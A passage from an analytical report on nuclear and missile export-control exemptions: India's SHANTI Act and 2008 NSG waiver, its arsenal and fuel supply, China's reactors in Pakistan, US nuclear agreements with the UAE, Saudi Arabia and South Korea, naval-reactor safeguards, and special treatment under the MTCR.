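In December 2025, India replaced both laws with the SHANTI Act (Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India), which lets private companies build, own and operate nuclear plants. *SHANTI Act and India's Nuclear Energy Governance Framework* (Oak and Budhwar, 2026) dates the bill's introduction to 15 December, and it received presidential assent five days later, according to New India Abroad. An operator can no longer sue a supplier merely because its equipment was defective, unless their contract provides for it. The act also raises the liability limit for operators of large reactors from 15 billion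 rupees to 30 billion, according to Nuclear Business Platform's *India's $214 Billion Nuclear Opening*.

The BJP, now in government, removed a protection it had helped write into the 2010 law. The Congress party, which had wanted to shield suppliers in 2010, objected. Its spokesman Jairam Ramesh called the removal a "U-turn" and linked it to pressure from Washington, according to National Herald's *Congress links SHANTI Bill to US nuclear liability push*.

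The new law had produced few visible results by the following summer. The government told parliament in July 2026 that it had granted no private licences because it was still drafting the rules, according to Webindia123's *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted* (2026). World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026) reported that the government opened the draft for public comment in August. American companies were preparing their comments later that month, according to The New Indian Express' *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India* (2026). No American reactor sale appears to have followed yet.

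The suppliers' exemption made American reactor sales legal, but it could not make them attractive to the seller or affordable for the buyer. *Back in Play*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, identifies openings for American companies in reactors and fuel but says that renewable power with storage is usually cheaper than new nuclear plants.

### Did imported fuel free uranium for weapons?

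Critics had warned that fuel imports would leave India with more of its own uranium for bombs. The effect depends on how much uranium India mined, how much its reactors used and how much plutonium it could make from the remainder.

*The India-US Nuclear Deal*, a set of slides from Harvard's Belfer Center, estimates that India's natural-uranium reactors, including those due to open by 2008, needed about 635 tonnes of uranium a year. The Dhruva weapons reactor and other small users needed another 45. Indian mines produced only about 300 tonnes a year, although new ones might add 150 to 200. The eight power reactors that India agreed to move under safeguards could run on imported uranium instead. Each has a capacity of 220 megawatts and needs about 45 tonnes of uranium dioxide a year, according to Indian Department of Atomic Energy figures cited by CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank.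 That amount contains about 40 tonnes of uranium.

| | Tonnes of uranium a year |
|---|---|
| Total Indian need | 680 |
| Need that imports could cover (eight reactors) | 320 |
| Need left for Indian mines | 360 |
| Indian production before new mines | 300 |
| Indian production with new mines | 450–500 |
| Surplus with imports and new mines | 90–140 |

Without imports, India would have been short of uranium even after opening the new mines. With imports but no new mines, it would still have been slightly short. With both, it might have had around 100 tonnes to spare.

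In the mid-2000s, India's two weapons reactors, CIRUS and Dhruva, used about 35 tonnes of uranium a year, according to the Arms Control Association. Tellis (2006), in *Atoms for War?*, estimated that India was separating 24 to 40 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. This works out at roughly one kilogram per tonne of uranium. At that rate, and with five kilograms of plutonium per weapon, a surplus of 90 to 140 tonnes of uranium would be enough for another 12 to 32 weapons a year, on top of the five to eight India could already make.

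Kimball reached a similar result in a 2006 article that Countercurrents reposted. He put India's production at six to ten bombs' worth a year and warned that fuel imports could raise it to several dozen. India would have had to irradiate the extra uranium in a new production reactor or in one or more of the eight power reactors it had kept outside safeguards. In *Fissile Materials in South Asia*, Mian, Nayyar and colleagues (2006) assessed the use of those power reactors. They also considered the fast breeder reactor that India was building outside safeguards, which could become a separate source of weapons plutonium.

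Tellis replied that uranium did not limit India's arsenal. India had about 78,000 tonnes in the ground. He calculated that all its reactors would need no more than about 36,000 tonnes over their remaining lives, even if the eight unsafeguarded ones used a quarter of their cores to make weapons plutonium. Using the cores this way would yield enough plutonium for more than 2,000 extra weapons. The current shortage came from too little mining and milling capacity, which India was already expanding. India was also making much less plutonium than it could, which suggested that it did not want the largest possible arsenal.

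Tellis's figures for reserves do not fully rebut the critics' argument, because a reactor cannot burn unmined uranium, and imports did relieve a real constraint during the shortage. But the annual figures do support him. The two weapons reactors together used less uranium than one small power reactor. India could have doubled its production of weapons plutonium by building another pair of such reactors and giving up the electricity from one 220-megawatt plant. A government determined to have more bombs would probably have accepted that loss.

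India does not seem to have used the opportunity the critics described. Kristensen and Norris (2012), in *New Nuclear Notebook*, estimated that it had 80 to 100 warheads. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, put the number at about 190 in January 2026. If both estimates are about right, India added six to eight warheads a year, which is close to what Kimball thought it could make before the deal. After CIRUS closed, Dhruva was India's only dedicated weapons reactor.

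Some of the new warheads probably contain plutonium that India had before the exemption. *Estimates of India's Fissile Material Stocks* put its stock of weapon-grade plutonium in 2008 at 648 kilograms, enough for about 130 weapons, or 440 kilograms if the reactors had run less efficiently. The latest estimate from the Federation of American Scientists is 730 kilograms, give or take 170, according to The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal?* (2026). The two estimates rest on different assumptions, so the difference does not measure production since 2008, but they make a large increase in the stock unlikely.

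India's arsenal would probably have grown without the exemption. India has been developing submarines and longer-range missiles, the missiles apparently with China in mind, and Pakistan still heavily influences its planning. The supply of launchers seems to limit the number of warheads more than the supply of plutonium does.

The critics were right that the deal would not stop India from producing more fissile material. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) reports that India is still making plutonium for weapons and highly enriched uranium for naval reactors. India also has about 10 tonnes of plutonium from unsafeguarded power reactors, which it intends to use as breeder fuel. This plutonium is lower-grade but could be used in weapons. South Asian Voices (2026) notes that the breeder reactor has now started a sustained chain reaction. If India uses the reactor to make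 weapon-grade plutonium, the 2006 warnings will seem much better founded than they do now.

### Closer ties with Washington

American arms sales to India grew from almost nothing in 2008 to more than $20 billion in total by 2020, according to the State Department. The two countries signed agreements on military logistics in 2016, secure communications in 2018 and geographic data in 2020. The United States also gave India easier access to many dual-use goods in 2018.

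In 2006 Robert Einhorn told Congress, in testimony published by CSIS, that the deal gave India "virtually all that they wanted", while American gains were "for the most part, speculative". Tellis argued in 2023 that the gamble had succeeded. He says the United States mainly wanted a strong India on China's border, rather than reactor sales, and could not build the relationship this required while treating India as a nuclear offender. By his account, India's weapons even serve American interests, because they help India resist China without American protection.

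The exemption's effect is hard to separate from the other causes of this change. The two governments had signed a ten-year defence framework in June 2005, weeks before they announced the nuclear plan, and India agreed to buy American C-130J transport aircraft early in 2008, months before the suppliers met. China's growing power gave both countries further reasons to cooperate. Still, India had resented American technology controls for three decades, and the two countries probably would not have reached the later agreements or become such close partners if Washington had kept the nuclear embargo in place.

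The suppliers' exemption for India also did not end American restrictions, because licensing officers still had many other rules to apply. Tellis complains that officials still routinely refused licences for goods with only a remote connection to India's nuclear or missile programmes, including advanced computing and X-ray equipment. BIS did not remove the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, home of the Dhruva reactor, from its list of restricted organisations until January 2025.

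### Admission to three regimes

India also wanted to join the groups that wrote the rules. To qualify, it aligned its control lists with theirs. It joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018.

The exemption helped India join the three regimes by establishing that a country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty could be treated as a responsible supplier. India also had something to offer, because it makes missiles, chemicals and advanced industrial goods that the members want controlled. Even so, Italy held up its application to the missile regime in 2015 during a dispute over two Italian marines whom India accused of killing fishermen. China belongs to none of the three regimes, which mattered a great deal for India.

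There is no public evidence that India has passed enrichment or reprocessing technology to other countries since 2008. Supporters of the exemption cite this as proof that the suppliers chose well, but India already had a good record on such technology, so the exemption may not have changed its behaviour. Its record on other goods is not as good. In October 2024 the United States sanctioned more than a dozen Indian companies, accusing them of supplying Russia's war effort. The Indian government replied that the companies had not broken Indian law. Both claims could be true, because India had adopted the regimes' lists but not the Western restrictions on Russia.

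### The blocked bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group

India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a week later. When the members met in Seoul that June, the United States lobbied for India, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi appealed directly to President Xi Jinping. The meeting ended without agreement.

China's chief arms control official, Wang Qun, said that applicants had to belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that China had not invented this requirement. He warned that exceptions would undermine the whole system. China later proposed that the members agree on a non-discriminatory formula for all countries outside the treaty before considering individual applications. India answered that treaty membership was a factor to consider and not a condition, and that the group had already dealt with the matter in 2008.

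India's reading of the admission rules was the better one, but admission required consensus, so a single objection could keep India out. China also had a stronger motive to object than it had in 2008. The exemption let other countries sell to India, whereas membership would give India a permanent veto that it could use against Pakistan. In December 2016, the Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi circulated a draft that reportedly tried to address this by having a new member promise not to block other applicants from outside the treaty, but it did not break the deadlock. Several other governments also wanted general criteria first, so China was less isolated than it had feared it would be in Vienna.

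India was still seeking support for its membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group in June 2026, when Slovakia promised a "constructive approach", according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. India loses little trade by being excluded, because the 2008 exemption still applies. But it cannot vote on changes to the guidelines, such as the 2011 rule on enrichment and reprocessing, or stop China from supplying reactors to Pakistan.

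Membership is also one of the few things the suppliers still have to offer India. Days after the exemption, Squassoni (2008) argued in *Missed Opportunity* that bringing India into the non-proliferation mainstream meant getting it to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests and to stop producing material for weapons. She feared the suppliers had made both harder by giving India most of what it wanted without asking for either. India has done neither, although it has not tested a weapon since the exemption.

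This is perhaps the critics' strongest argument, because it does not depend on India having built more bombs. The suppliers could have held out for more concessions. But India had come close to walking away from the Vienna meeting over a demand that trade end automatically after a nuclear test, and a halt to production would have been a much bigger demand. With France, Russia and the United States all eager to sell, the suppliers might have got firmer language on testing, but they were much less likely to get India to stop making plutonium.

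## Which other countries have obtained special nuclear treatment?

India is the only country that the Nuclear Suppliers Group has exempted by name. Other governments got special treatment from individual suppliers, usually the United States. American 123 agreements normally require a partner to get US consent before enriching or reprocessing material covered by the agreement, but the United States can relax that requirement without asking other suppliers. Pakistan, by contrast, bought reactors from China in sales that the group's rules appear to forbid.

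| Recipient | What it obtained | From whom | What it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom | Fuel without US consent rights over reprocessing, until 1995 | United States | Agreement to hold talks |
| Japan | Advance consent to reprocess | United States | Acceptance of tighter US controls |
| Pakistan | Reactors without full-scope safeguards | China | Safeguards on those reactors |
| United Arab Emirates | Nuclear trade and a right to reopen the terms | United States | No enrichment or reprocessing |
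| Saudi Arabia | Nuclear trade without an Additional Protocol, and a possible path to enrichment | United States | Extra inspections at some sites, and a preference for approved suppliers |
| South Korea | Political support for enrichment, reprocessing and submarines | United States | Part of a wider economic and security package |
| Australia | Submarine reactors and their fuel | United States and United Kingdom | A promise not to enrich, reprocess or make the fuel |

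### Euratom and Japan

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) handles nuclear trade for the countries that now form the European Union. Its early agreements with the United States let members reprocess American fuel without asking permission. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which led to the dispute over India's fuel for Tarapur, also made US consent to reprocessing a condition of supply. Congress exempted Euratom for two years if it agreed to discuss the matter, and let the president extend the exemption one year at a time. Carter did so in 1980, and his successors renewed the exemption until the old agreement expired at the end of 1995.

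Britain and France had large reprocessing industries and did not want to give the United States a veto over them. The 1996 agreement gave the United States consent rights but granted much of the consent in advance. An exemption that Congress had meant to be temporary therefore lasted more than 17 years, and Euratom kept most of its freedom afterwards. India lost its American fuel under the same law, but unlike Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon members, it had refused full-scope safeguards.

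Japan also had to negotiate over reprocessing. In 1977 the Carter administration objected to a new plant at Tokai that would handle American-supplied fuel, then allowed it to operate under temporary arrangements. A new agreement in 1988 replaced these with 30 years' advance consent for a whole programme, so Washington no longer had to approve each batch of fuel. In return, Japan accepted the tighter controls that Congress had demanded in 1978.

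Japan now owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. All of Japan's nuclear material is under safeguards, so the consent did not require an exemption from the suppliers' rules. It did not involve American technology either. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States has never transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state.

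### China's reactors in Pakistan

China contracted to build a power reactor at Chashma, in Pakistan's Punjab province, in 1990 and a second in 2000, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Pakistan*. China was not yet a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so it did not have to insist on full-scope safeguards. Kan recounts in *China's Nuclear Technology Sales To Pakistan* that the Bush administration supported China's application to join in 2004 despite concern in Congress about these sales.

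NSG members accepted that the second reactor, still unfinished, was grandfathered. *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (Hibbs 2011), citing people who were there, reports that China told the members which goods it was still committed to export under its old agreement with Pakistan, and said it did not intend to sell Pakistan any more power reactors.

In March 2010 Hibbs, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, saw two more Chashma reactors on a display of Chinese construction projects at an industry exhibition in Beijing. The Hindu reported that the contract for the two 340-megawatt units was worth $2.375 billion. According to NTI, an American non-proliferation organisation, China's foreign ministry said the expansion was part of a 2003 agreement with Pakistan.

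China had made that agreement a year before it joined the group, so grandfathering could apply. But the agreement has no end date, according to IDSA, a research institute in New Delhi. If every later sale under it were exempt, China could supply Pakistan indefinitely without ever having to meet the full-scope condition. The list from 2004 also weakens China's case, because China would have had little reason to specify particular goods if it believed all future sales were exempt. The United States accepts only the first two reactors as consistent with China's commitments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026).

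At the suppliers' annual meeting in June 2010, the United States and several other members asked China to explain itself. Chinese officials replied vaguely that all their exports would follow the guidelines. The United States said China should ask the group for an exemption, but China insisted that it did not need one. Asking would have been risky because, as the American Foreign Policy Council points out, if the members had refused, China could have gone ahead only by openly defying them.

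The IAEA approved safeguards for the two new reactors. This satisfied the Non-Proliferation Treaty but not the suppliers' stricter rule. China started building the first reactor in late May 2011, a few weeks before the group met in Noordwijk. The United States and European governments made statements about the sale at that meeting, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Both reactors were supplying electricity by mid-2017. China has since taken on a fifth reactor at Chashma and two near Karachi.

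The group could not stop the sales because the Chinese government licenses Chinese exports. No court or committee rules on disputes about the guidelines, and China could veto any joint finding that it had broken them. Other governments could have threatened to restrict their own trade with China, but they wanted its cooperation on other issues. The Obama administration, for example, wanted Chinese support for sanctions on Iran (The Washington Times, 2013).

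### Did India's exemption cause the later sales?

The Express Tribune's *Pak-China civil nuclear deal to be okayed by NSG* (2010) quoted an expert who said that the American deal with India had probably emboldened China. Hibbs called the India deal a "game changer" for China and Pakistan. In 2008 China had told the Nuclear Suppliers Group that it favoured India's exemption on the principle of non-discrimination, and it had tried to make it easier for Pakistan to get a similar one.

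However, China had been building reactors in Pakistan since the 1990s, and its legal argument relied on an agreement older than the India deal, so it could have made the same argument if the suppliers had turned India down. If China had been relying on India as a precedent, the obvious course would have been to request an exemption for Pakistan, which it avoided doing.

India's exemption probably did more to weaken other suppliers' objections to China's reactor sales to Pakistan than to cause those sales. Before 2008, the other suppliers could have told China that nobody should sell reactors to a nuclear-armed country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By 2010, several of them were trying to sell reactors to India. They could still object that the United States had asked for permission and China had not, but that was a complaint about procedure. They could also argue that A.Q. Khan's black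 market made Pakistan a worse risk, but this meant judging the two countries separately instead of applying a common rule.

### Pakistan's request and the case for general criteria

Pakistan kept asking for the same access to nuclear trade as India after 2008. It also raised the issue in its security talks with Washington, according to The Washington Times (2010). It has not obtained an exemption.

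In June 2011 Hibbs and two Carnegie colleagues, Toby Dalton and George Perkovich, proposed that the suppliers replace decisions about individual countries with criteria that any country without full-scope safeguards could meet to qualify for civilian nuclear trade. Pakistan would have a reason to improve its conduct, and China could sell reactors there with the suppliers' approval. Otherwise, they thought, members would tacitly accept China's claim and the rules would lose credibility. They expected fierce opposition from governments that regarded the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state as fixed. General criteria would also have offered nuclear trade to more countries outside the treaty.

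The suppliers can agree on general criteria, at least for restricting trade. Their 2011 rule on enrichment and reprocessing names no country but sets conditions that every buyer must meet. Hibbs (2011), in *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade*, describes it as a compromise between governments that worried about the technology spreading and governments that feared discrimination.

Criteria for opening trade are harder to negotiate because everyone can work out which country would benefit. By 2011 India already had its exemption, so neither India nor its sponsor, the United States, had much reason to bargain for a rule that might help Pakistan. The members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group would have had a better chance of agreeing on criteria before September 2008, while the United States still needed their consent to the exemption. The rivalry between India and Pakistan also hindered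 the later attempt to set criteria for membership.

### The Emirati agreement

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not prohibit enrichment or reprocessing under safeguards, but it promised to do neither in its 2009 agreement with the United States. Supporters call this promise the "gold standard", and many also apply the term to a requirement to accept the Additional Protocol's wider inspections. The UAE thus accepted more restrictions than the treaty required in exchange for nuclear trade, which India got with fewer.

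Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, counts 26 U.S. nuclear cooperation agreements in force and finds that only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet the gold standard. The UAE's agreement lets it ask for a revision if the United States gives another country in the region a more favourable deal, but the UAE would have to negotiate any change because the terms do not adjust automatically.

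### The Saudi agreement

Saudi Arabia negotiated with the United States for more than a decade because it refused to give up enrichment or accept the Additional Protocol. The Trump administration dropped both demands. The two energy ministers signed a 30-year agreement in July 2026, and President Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August.

The US-Saudi agreement requires a two-year joint study, after which the two governments may agree in writing to enrichment of up to 5 per cent. It does not commit the United States to supply enrichment technology. A second study could lead to enrichment to 20 per cent, a level that takes most of the technical work needed to reach weapons grade. Press reports describe a possible "black box" plant on Saudi soil, which Americans would build and run without giving Saudi staff access to the centrifuges. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that if the study's findings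 were against such a plant, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment without the United States after ten years. Two confidential letters accompany the agreement and may settle some of these points.

Saudi Arabia accepted a special safeguards agreement in place of the Additional Protocol. The IAEA's board must approve the agreement before any nuclear cooperation begins. It covers only sites where the two countries work together, which inspectors could visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if already there. Kimball and two colleagues object in a November 2026 brief for the Arms Control Association that inspectors would have no assured access to undeclared sites and could not visit centrifuge workshops that held no nuclear material. This matters because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would build a bomb if Iran did.

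American officials have defended the agreement partly on the grounds that few countries meet the gold standard. Menton accepts this argument on enrichment but not on inspections, because Argentina and Brazil are the only current US partners that have not adopted an Additional Protocol, and they inspect each other under a regional arrangement.

The agreement may also conflict with the suppliers' 2011 rule, championed by the United States, that a buyer of enrichment technology should have an Additional Protocol or, "pending this", other appropriate safeguards arranged with the IAEA. Washington could argue that the special agreement qualifies, but "pending" implies that the buyer will eventually adopt the protocol, and Saudi Arabia has refused to. The public assessment that the administration sent to Congress does not discuss the problem. Signing the agreement did not breach the rule, because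 no technology has been transferred. If the United States did transfer it, other suppliers could protest but would have no more power to stop the sale than they had over Chashma.

On 8 December 2026 the US Senate voted 49 to 50 against taking up a resolution to block the US-Saudi nuclear agreement, according to Al-Monitor's *Senate rejects bid to block US-Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). The agreement could now enter into force before the end of the month. It was much easier to get through Congress than India's 2008 agreement, which both houses had to approve because India lacked full-scope safeguards. Saudi Arabia's takes effect unless Congress blocks it, and Trump could have vetoed a resolution to do so.

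The U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement still faces two obstacles. Trump wrote in July that the deal was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the text contains no such condition. Democrats also won both houses of Congress in November and, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), could make the agreement difficult to carry out. Congress has held up a nuclear agreement before. After the United States signed one with China in 1985, Congress required the president to certify China's non-proliferation record before trade could begin, and President Clinton did not do so until 1998.

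### South Korea's fuel plans

South Korea's agreement with the United States allows it to enrich uranium to less than 20 per cent if a joint high-level commission approves. The United States opposed using this option for years, but Trump reversed that position in November 2025, and the two governments are now negotiating the scope of an enrichment programme. South Korea would have to use its own technology or buy it from a non-US supplier. Trump has also backed South Korean reprocessing, which Seoul has long wanted, partly because Japan already has permission.

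These promises came from an October 2025 summit with President Lee Jae Myung, which also covered nuclear-powered submarines and economic matters. Formal talks on carrying them out opened in June 2026 (Park, 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*). That month, Eliot Kang, a former US assistant secretary of state, warned that discussion in South Korea of acquiring nuclear weapons could complicate the talks (Lee, 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*).

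### Naval reactors and the gap in safeguards

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars non-nuclear-weapon states from making nuclear weapons but not from powering warships with reactors. Inspectors cannot follow fuel on a submarine at sea, so Article 14 of the IAEA's standard full-scope agreement lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for naval reactors. The state must promise not to use the material in weapons and must agree with the agency on an arrangement that sets out, as far as possible, how long and under what circumstances safeguards will not apply. It must tell the agency the total quantity and composition of the material but need not disclose classified details of the reactor. Safeguards resume when the material returns to civilian use.

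A government could build a bomb with material it had lawfully kept from inspectors for years. No non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty has yet put a nuclear-powered submarine into service, so negotiators have no precedent to follow.

Australia may be another example. Under AUKUS, a security partnership announced in 2021, the United States and the United Kingdom are helping it acquire nuclear-powered submarines. The submarines' reactors run on weapons-grade uranium, but the partners plan to deliver them as sealed units with enough fuel for the submarine's whole life, so it would be hard for Australia to remove the uranium without disabling a submarine. Australia has also promised not to enrich uranium, reprocess used fuel or make fuel for the submarines, so it would have no plant to turn the used fuel into weapons material. China still argues that the transfer would violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation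 Treaty.

Brazil has been working on a naval reactor since the 1970s and does not need AUKUS to justify it. In 2022 it opened talks with the IAEA on an arrangement under a similar provision of its own safeguards agreement. Brazil can reasonably ask for the same secrecy as Australia, but its case is harder to inspect because it enriches its own uranium and makes its own fuel, so material would pass through several plants before reaching a submarine. If the IAEA gave up access to those plants as well, inspectors could no longer track material at the stages where it is easiest to divert.

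South Korea would fall between the two. It plans to build its own submarines but wants American fuel, and it formally told the IAEA in September 2026 that it wanted to discuss an Article 14 arrangement, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). In November its defence procurement agency approved a plan to start the project in 2027 and deploy the first submarine in the late 2030s.

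South Korea has not yet secured fuel for its nuclear submarine project. Its civil agreement with the United States rules out military use, so South Korea wants a separate agreement under section 91 of the US Atomic Energy Act, which covers military cooperation. Bahk (2026) reported in *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* that a South Korean official cited AUKUS as the precedent. Negotiators had held only one vice-ministerial meeting that dealt with the fuel.

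### How often did one case lead to the next?

Critics of almost every agreement warned that other countries would demand the same terms. In these cases, Pakistan and South Korea clearly did. Pakistan cited India, and South Korea cited first Japan on reprocessing and then Australia on submarines. The other cases are less clearly responses to earlier exemptions. China defended its sales to Pakistan by citing an old contract, and Brazil's submarine programme is decades older than AUKUS. Saudi Arabia had insisted on keeping its right to enrich long before Washington became open to enrichment by South Korea.

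Citing another country's deal has not been enough to obtain special treatment. Pakistan never received an exemption like India's, although it had China as a supplier and a similar legal position. South Korea waited decades for Washington to relax its opposition to reprocessing, and it still has no submarine fuel.

The UAE has the firmest claim to special treatment because the United States put that claim in writing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* asks whether the Emiratis might now want a relaxation similar to Saudi Arabia's. Once the Saudi agreement is in force, the UAE can request one under its own agreement without arguing that the two countries are alike.

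## How has the missile control regime treated special cases?

The members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) have not needed an exemption like India's, because their main rule, a presumption against certain exports, lets each government decide when a sale is justified. Most special treatment has come from the United States, which set its own terms for countries that wanted to join and later changed how it applied the rule to drones.

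### The range and payload rule

The presumption covers Category I items, such as missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, whatever their intended use. According to the Congressional Research Service, a government that approves such an export must obtain a binding promise that the buyer will not pass the item on without that government's consent, and must take responsibility for ensuring that the buyer uses it only as declared. The only exports the guidelines ban outright are production facilities for Category I systems.

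A missile can usually fly further with a lighter load, so a maker could stay under the limit by advertising a heavy warhead and a range of 290 kilometres. Members therefore consider how far a missile could fly with a smaller payload. The Federation of American Scientists' *Other Rocket and UAV Systems* points out that this may differ significantly from the manufacturer's specifications.

South Korea's Hyunmoo-4 ballistic missile reportedly carries 2,000 kilograms for 800 kilometres. With half that payload it would fly more than 1,000 kilometres, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Solid Ambitions* (2020). The Hyunmoo-4 is far above the Category I threshold with either payload, but taking this trade-off between payload and range into account can move a smaller missile from Category II to Category I.

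### What new members had to give up

The MTCR's guidelines cover exports and do not stop members from building missiles for themselves. Wagner (2001) explains in *S. Korea, U.S. Agree on Missile Guidelines, MTCR Membership* that in 1993 the United States decided to support new members only if they gave up all missiles above the export threshold, with an exception for nuclear-weapon states. Because admission requires consensus, the United States could enforce this condition without persuading other members to adopt it. It did not apply the condition to every applicant, and India joined in 2016 with missiles whose range far exceeded the threshold.

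Brazil had several military missile projects and was also developing a space rocket, the VLS. Space rockets use much of the same technology as long-range missiles, and in 1992 American policy barred exports to both kinds of Brazilian programme, according to a document published by the Wilson Center (1992). Brazil's government renounced long-range military missiles in 1995, and the regime's members admitted Brazil at their meeting in Bonn that October. Brazil kept the VLS and first tried to launch it in 1997.

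Membership did not entitle Brazil to American help with the rocket. Vann Van Diepen, a former senior non-proliferation official at the State Department, recalls in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* that the 1993 policy also discouraged American exports to new members' space programmes. The United States generally supported only the European and Japanese programmes, which it had helped before the MTCR existed.

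Ukraine had inherited a large part of the Soviet missile industry and bargained harder. It already followed the regime's guidelines without being a member, which let it keep developing military missiles of limited range but restricted its work with members' space companies. American officials' main inducement to join was access to the space market, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bringing Ukraine Into the MTCR*.

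In March 1998 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright announced that the United States would support Ukraine's entry into the regime without insisting that it give up all its offensive missile programmes, a condition that, according to the Arms Control Association, Washington had set for all earlier new members. Ukraine joined that year and kept the right to missiles with ranges of up to 500 kilometres. On the day of Albright's announcement, Ukraine agreed not to supply turbines for the reactor Russia was building at Bushehr in Iran, which gave the Americans a reason to be flexible about missiles.

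### South Korea's missile guidelines

South Korea accepted limits on its missiles long before it joined the regime. In 1979 it agreed not to build ballistic missiles with a range over 180 kilometres, and the United States supplied missile technology in return. Washington wanted to keep South Korea from developing nuclear weapons, as Kim (2021) recounts in *U.S. Lifts Missile Limits on South Korea*. The two governments loosened these guidelines four times before ending them, and have never published the text.

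| Year | Maximum range of ballistic missiles | Maximum payload | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg | |
| 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg | South Korea may build civilian rockets of any range |
| 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg | South Korea may build larger drones |
| 2017 | 800 km | None | |
| 2020 | 800 km | None | Civilian rockets may use solid fuel without restriction |
| 2021 | None | None | The guidelines end |

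South Korea asked for the first change in 1995 because North Korea's missiles were improving. During the five years of talks, both governments denied press reports that South Korea was developing missiles that broke the 1979 agreement. On 17 January 2001 South Korea announced the new limit of 300 kilometres, and the State Department's *S. Korea's New Missile Guidelines Balance Security, Non-Proliferation* (2001) promised American support for its immediate membership of the regime. The members admitted South Korea unanimously on 26 March, according to the Arms Control Association's *South Korea Joins MTCR* (2001).

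The 300-kilometre limit matched what the United States was asking of new members, but it lasted only 11 years. In 2010 North Korea sank a South Korean warship and shelled an island, and South Korea wanted missiles that could reach all of the North from its own territory. The United States agreed to raise the limit to 800 kilometres in October 2012. Michael Elleman, a missile expert quoted by Davenport in *South Korea Extends Missile Range*, called the damage to the MTCR "troublesome" but thought people should not overestimate it. A State Department official replied that the change did not affect South Korea's promises about exports.

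The official was right about the MTCR's rules, which did not limit South Korea's own missiles. But the United States had made restraint a condition of South Korea's joining, and then released South Korea from that condition. The other members had admitted South Korea on those terms and had no formal say when the United States changed them.

The United States and South Korea removed the payload limit on South Korean missiles in 2017, while North Korea was making rapid progress with its own. This also weakened the 800-kilometre range limit, because South Korea could now build a missile like the Hyunmoo-4, which would fly farther than that with a lighter warhead.

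The 2020 revision concerned rockets for launching satellites. Solid-fuel rockets need less preparation before launch than liquid-fuel ones, so they also make better weapons. Kim Hyun-chong, South Korea's deputy national security adviser, argued that solid-fuel rockets were a cheaper way to launch small surveillance satellites, and compared using a liquid-fuel rocket to delivering a bowl of noodles in a ten-ton truck.

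In May 2021 South Korea ended the guidelines. The White House's *U.S.-ROK Leaders' Joint Statement* (2021) presents this as a South Korean decision that followed consultations and that the two presidents "acknowledged".

### China's promises from outside

China has never belonged to the MTCR, but it has repeatedly promised the United States that it would follow some or all of the regime's rules. In this it resembled the cooperating states of the Cold War. In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies over missile sales to Pakistan. China promised in February 1992 to observe the guidelines, and the United States lifted the sanctions in March.

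The two governments soon disagreed about what China had promised. China's M-11 missile had an advertised range of 280 kilometres, just under the 300-kilometre limit, but it carried about 800 kilograms. With a 500-kilogram payload it could fly more than 300 kilometres, so the United States considered it a Category I missile. The United States imposed new sanctions in August 1993 over transfers of M-11 technology to Pakistan, and China denied breaking its word. In October 1994 China agreed not to export surface-to-surface missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The United States then lifted the 1993 sanctions.

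In a third bargain, in November 2000, China promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and to publish a list of the missile technology it controlled. In return, the United States waived sanctions for earlier Chinese sales to Iran and Pakistan and agreed to resume processing licences for Chinese rockets to launch American satellites. Less than a year later, the United States sanctioned another Chinese company over sales to Pakistan.

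China published its control list in 2002 and applied to join the MTCR in 2004. The members did not reach consensus, and the United States in particular doubted that China enforced its controls. American officials were still complaining in 2020, when Ford (2020), in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, named Chinese organisations as the main source of missile equipment for programmes in Iran, North Korea, Syria and Pakistan. (Christopher Ford was then an assistant secretary of state.)

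Sanctions relief got China to make more precise promises and to write controls into its own law, but it did not settle the dispute over compliance. The United States could restore sanctions when it thought China had cheated, but it had no inspectors to verify this. China also continues to set its own control thresholds. In October 2026 it tightened controls on some higher-risk drones and related equipment and eased them for products in wide civilian use, according to Chen's *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (2026).

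### How the United States reinterpreted the rule for drones

Many large military drones meet the Category I definition. The United States had sold such drones to Britain, France, Germany and Italy, all members of the MTCR, but was reluctant to sell them to others. American officials discussed changing the rule for slower drones, including at five meetings of technical experts and two plenaries, and revised their proposal several times before the United States reinterpreted the rule in 2020.

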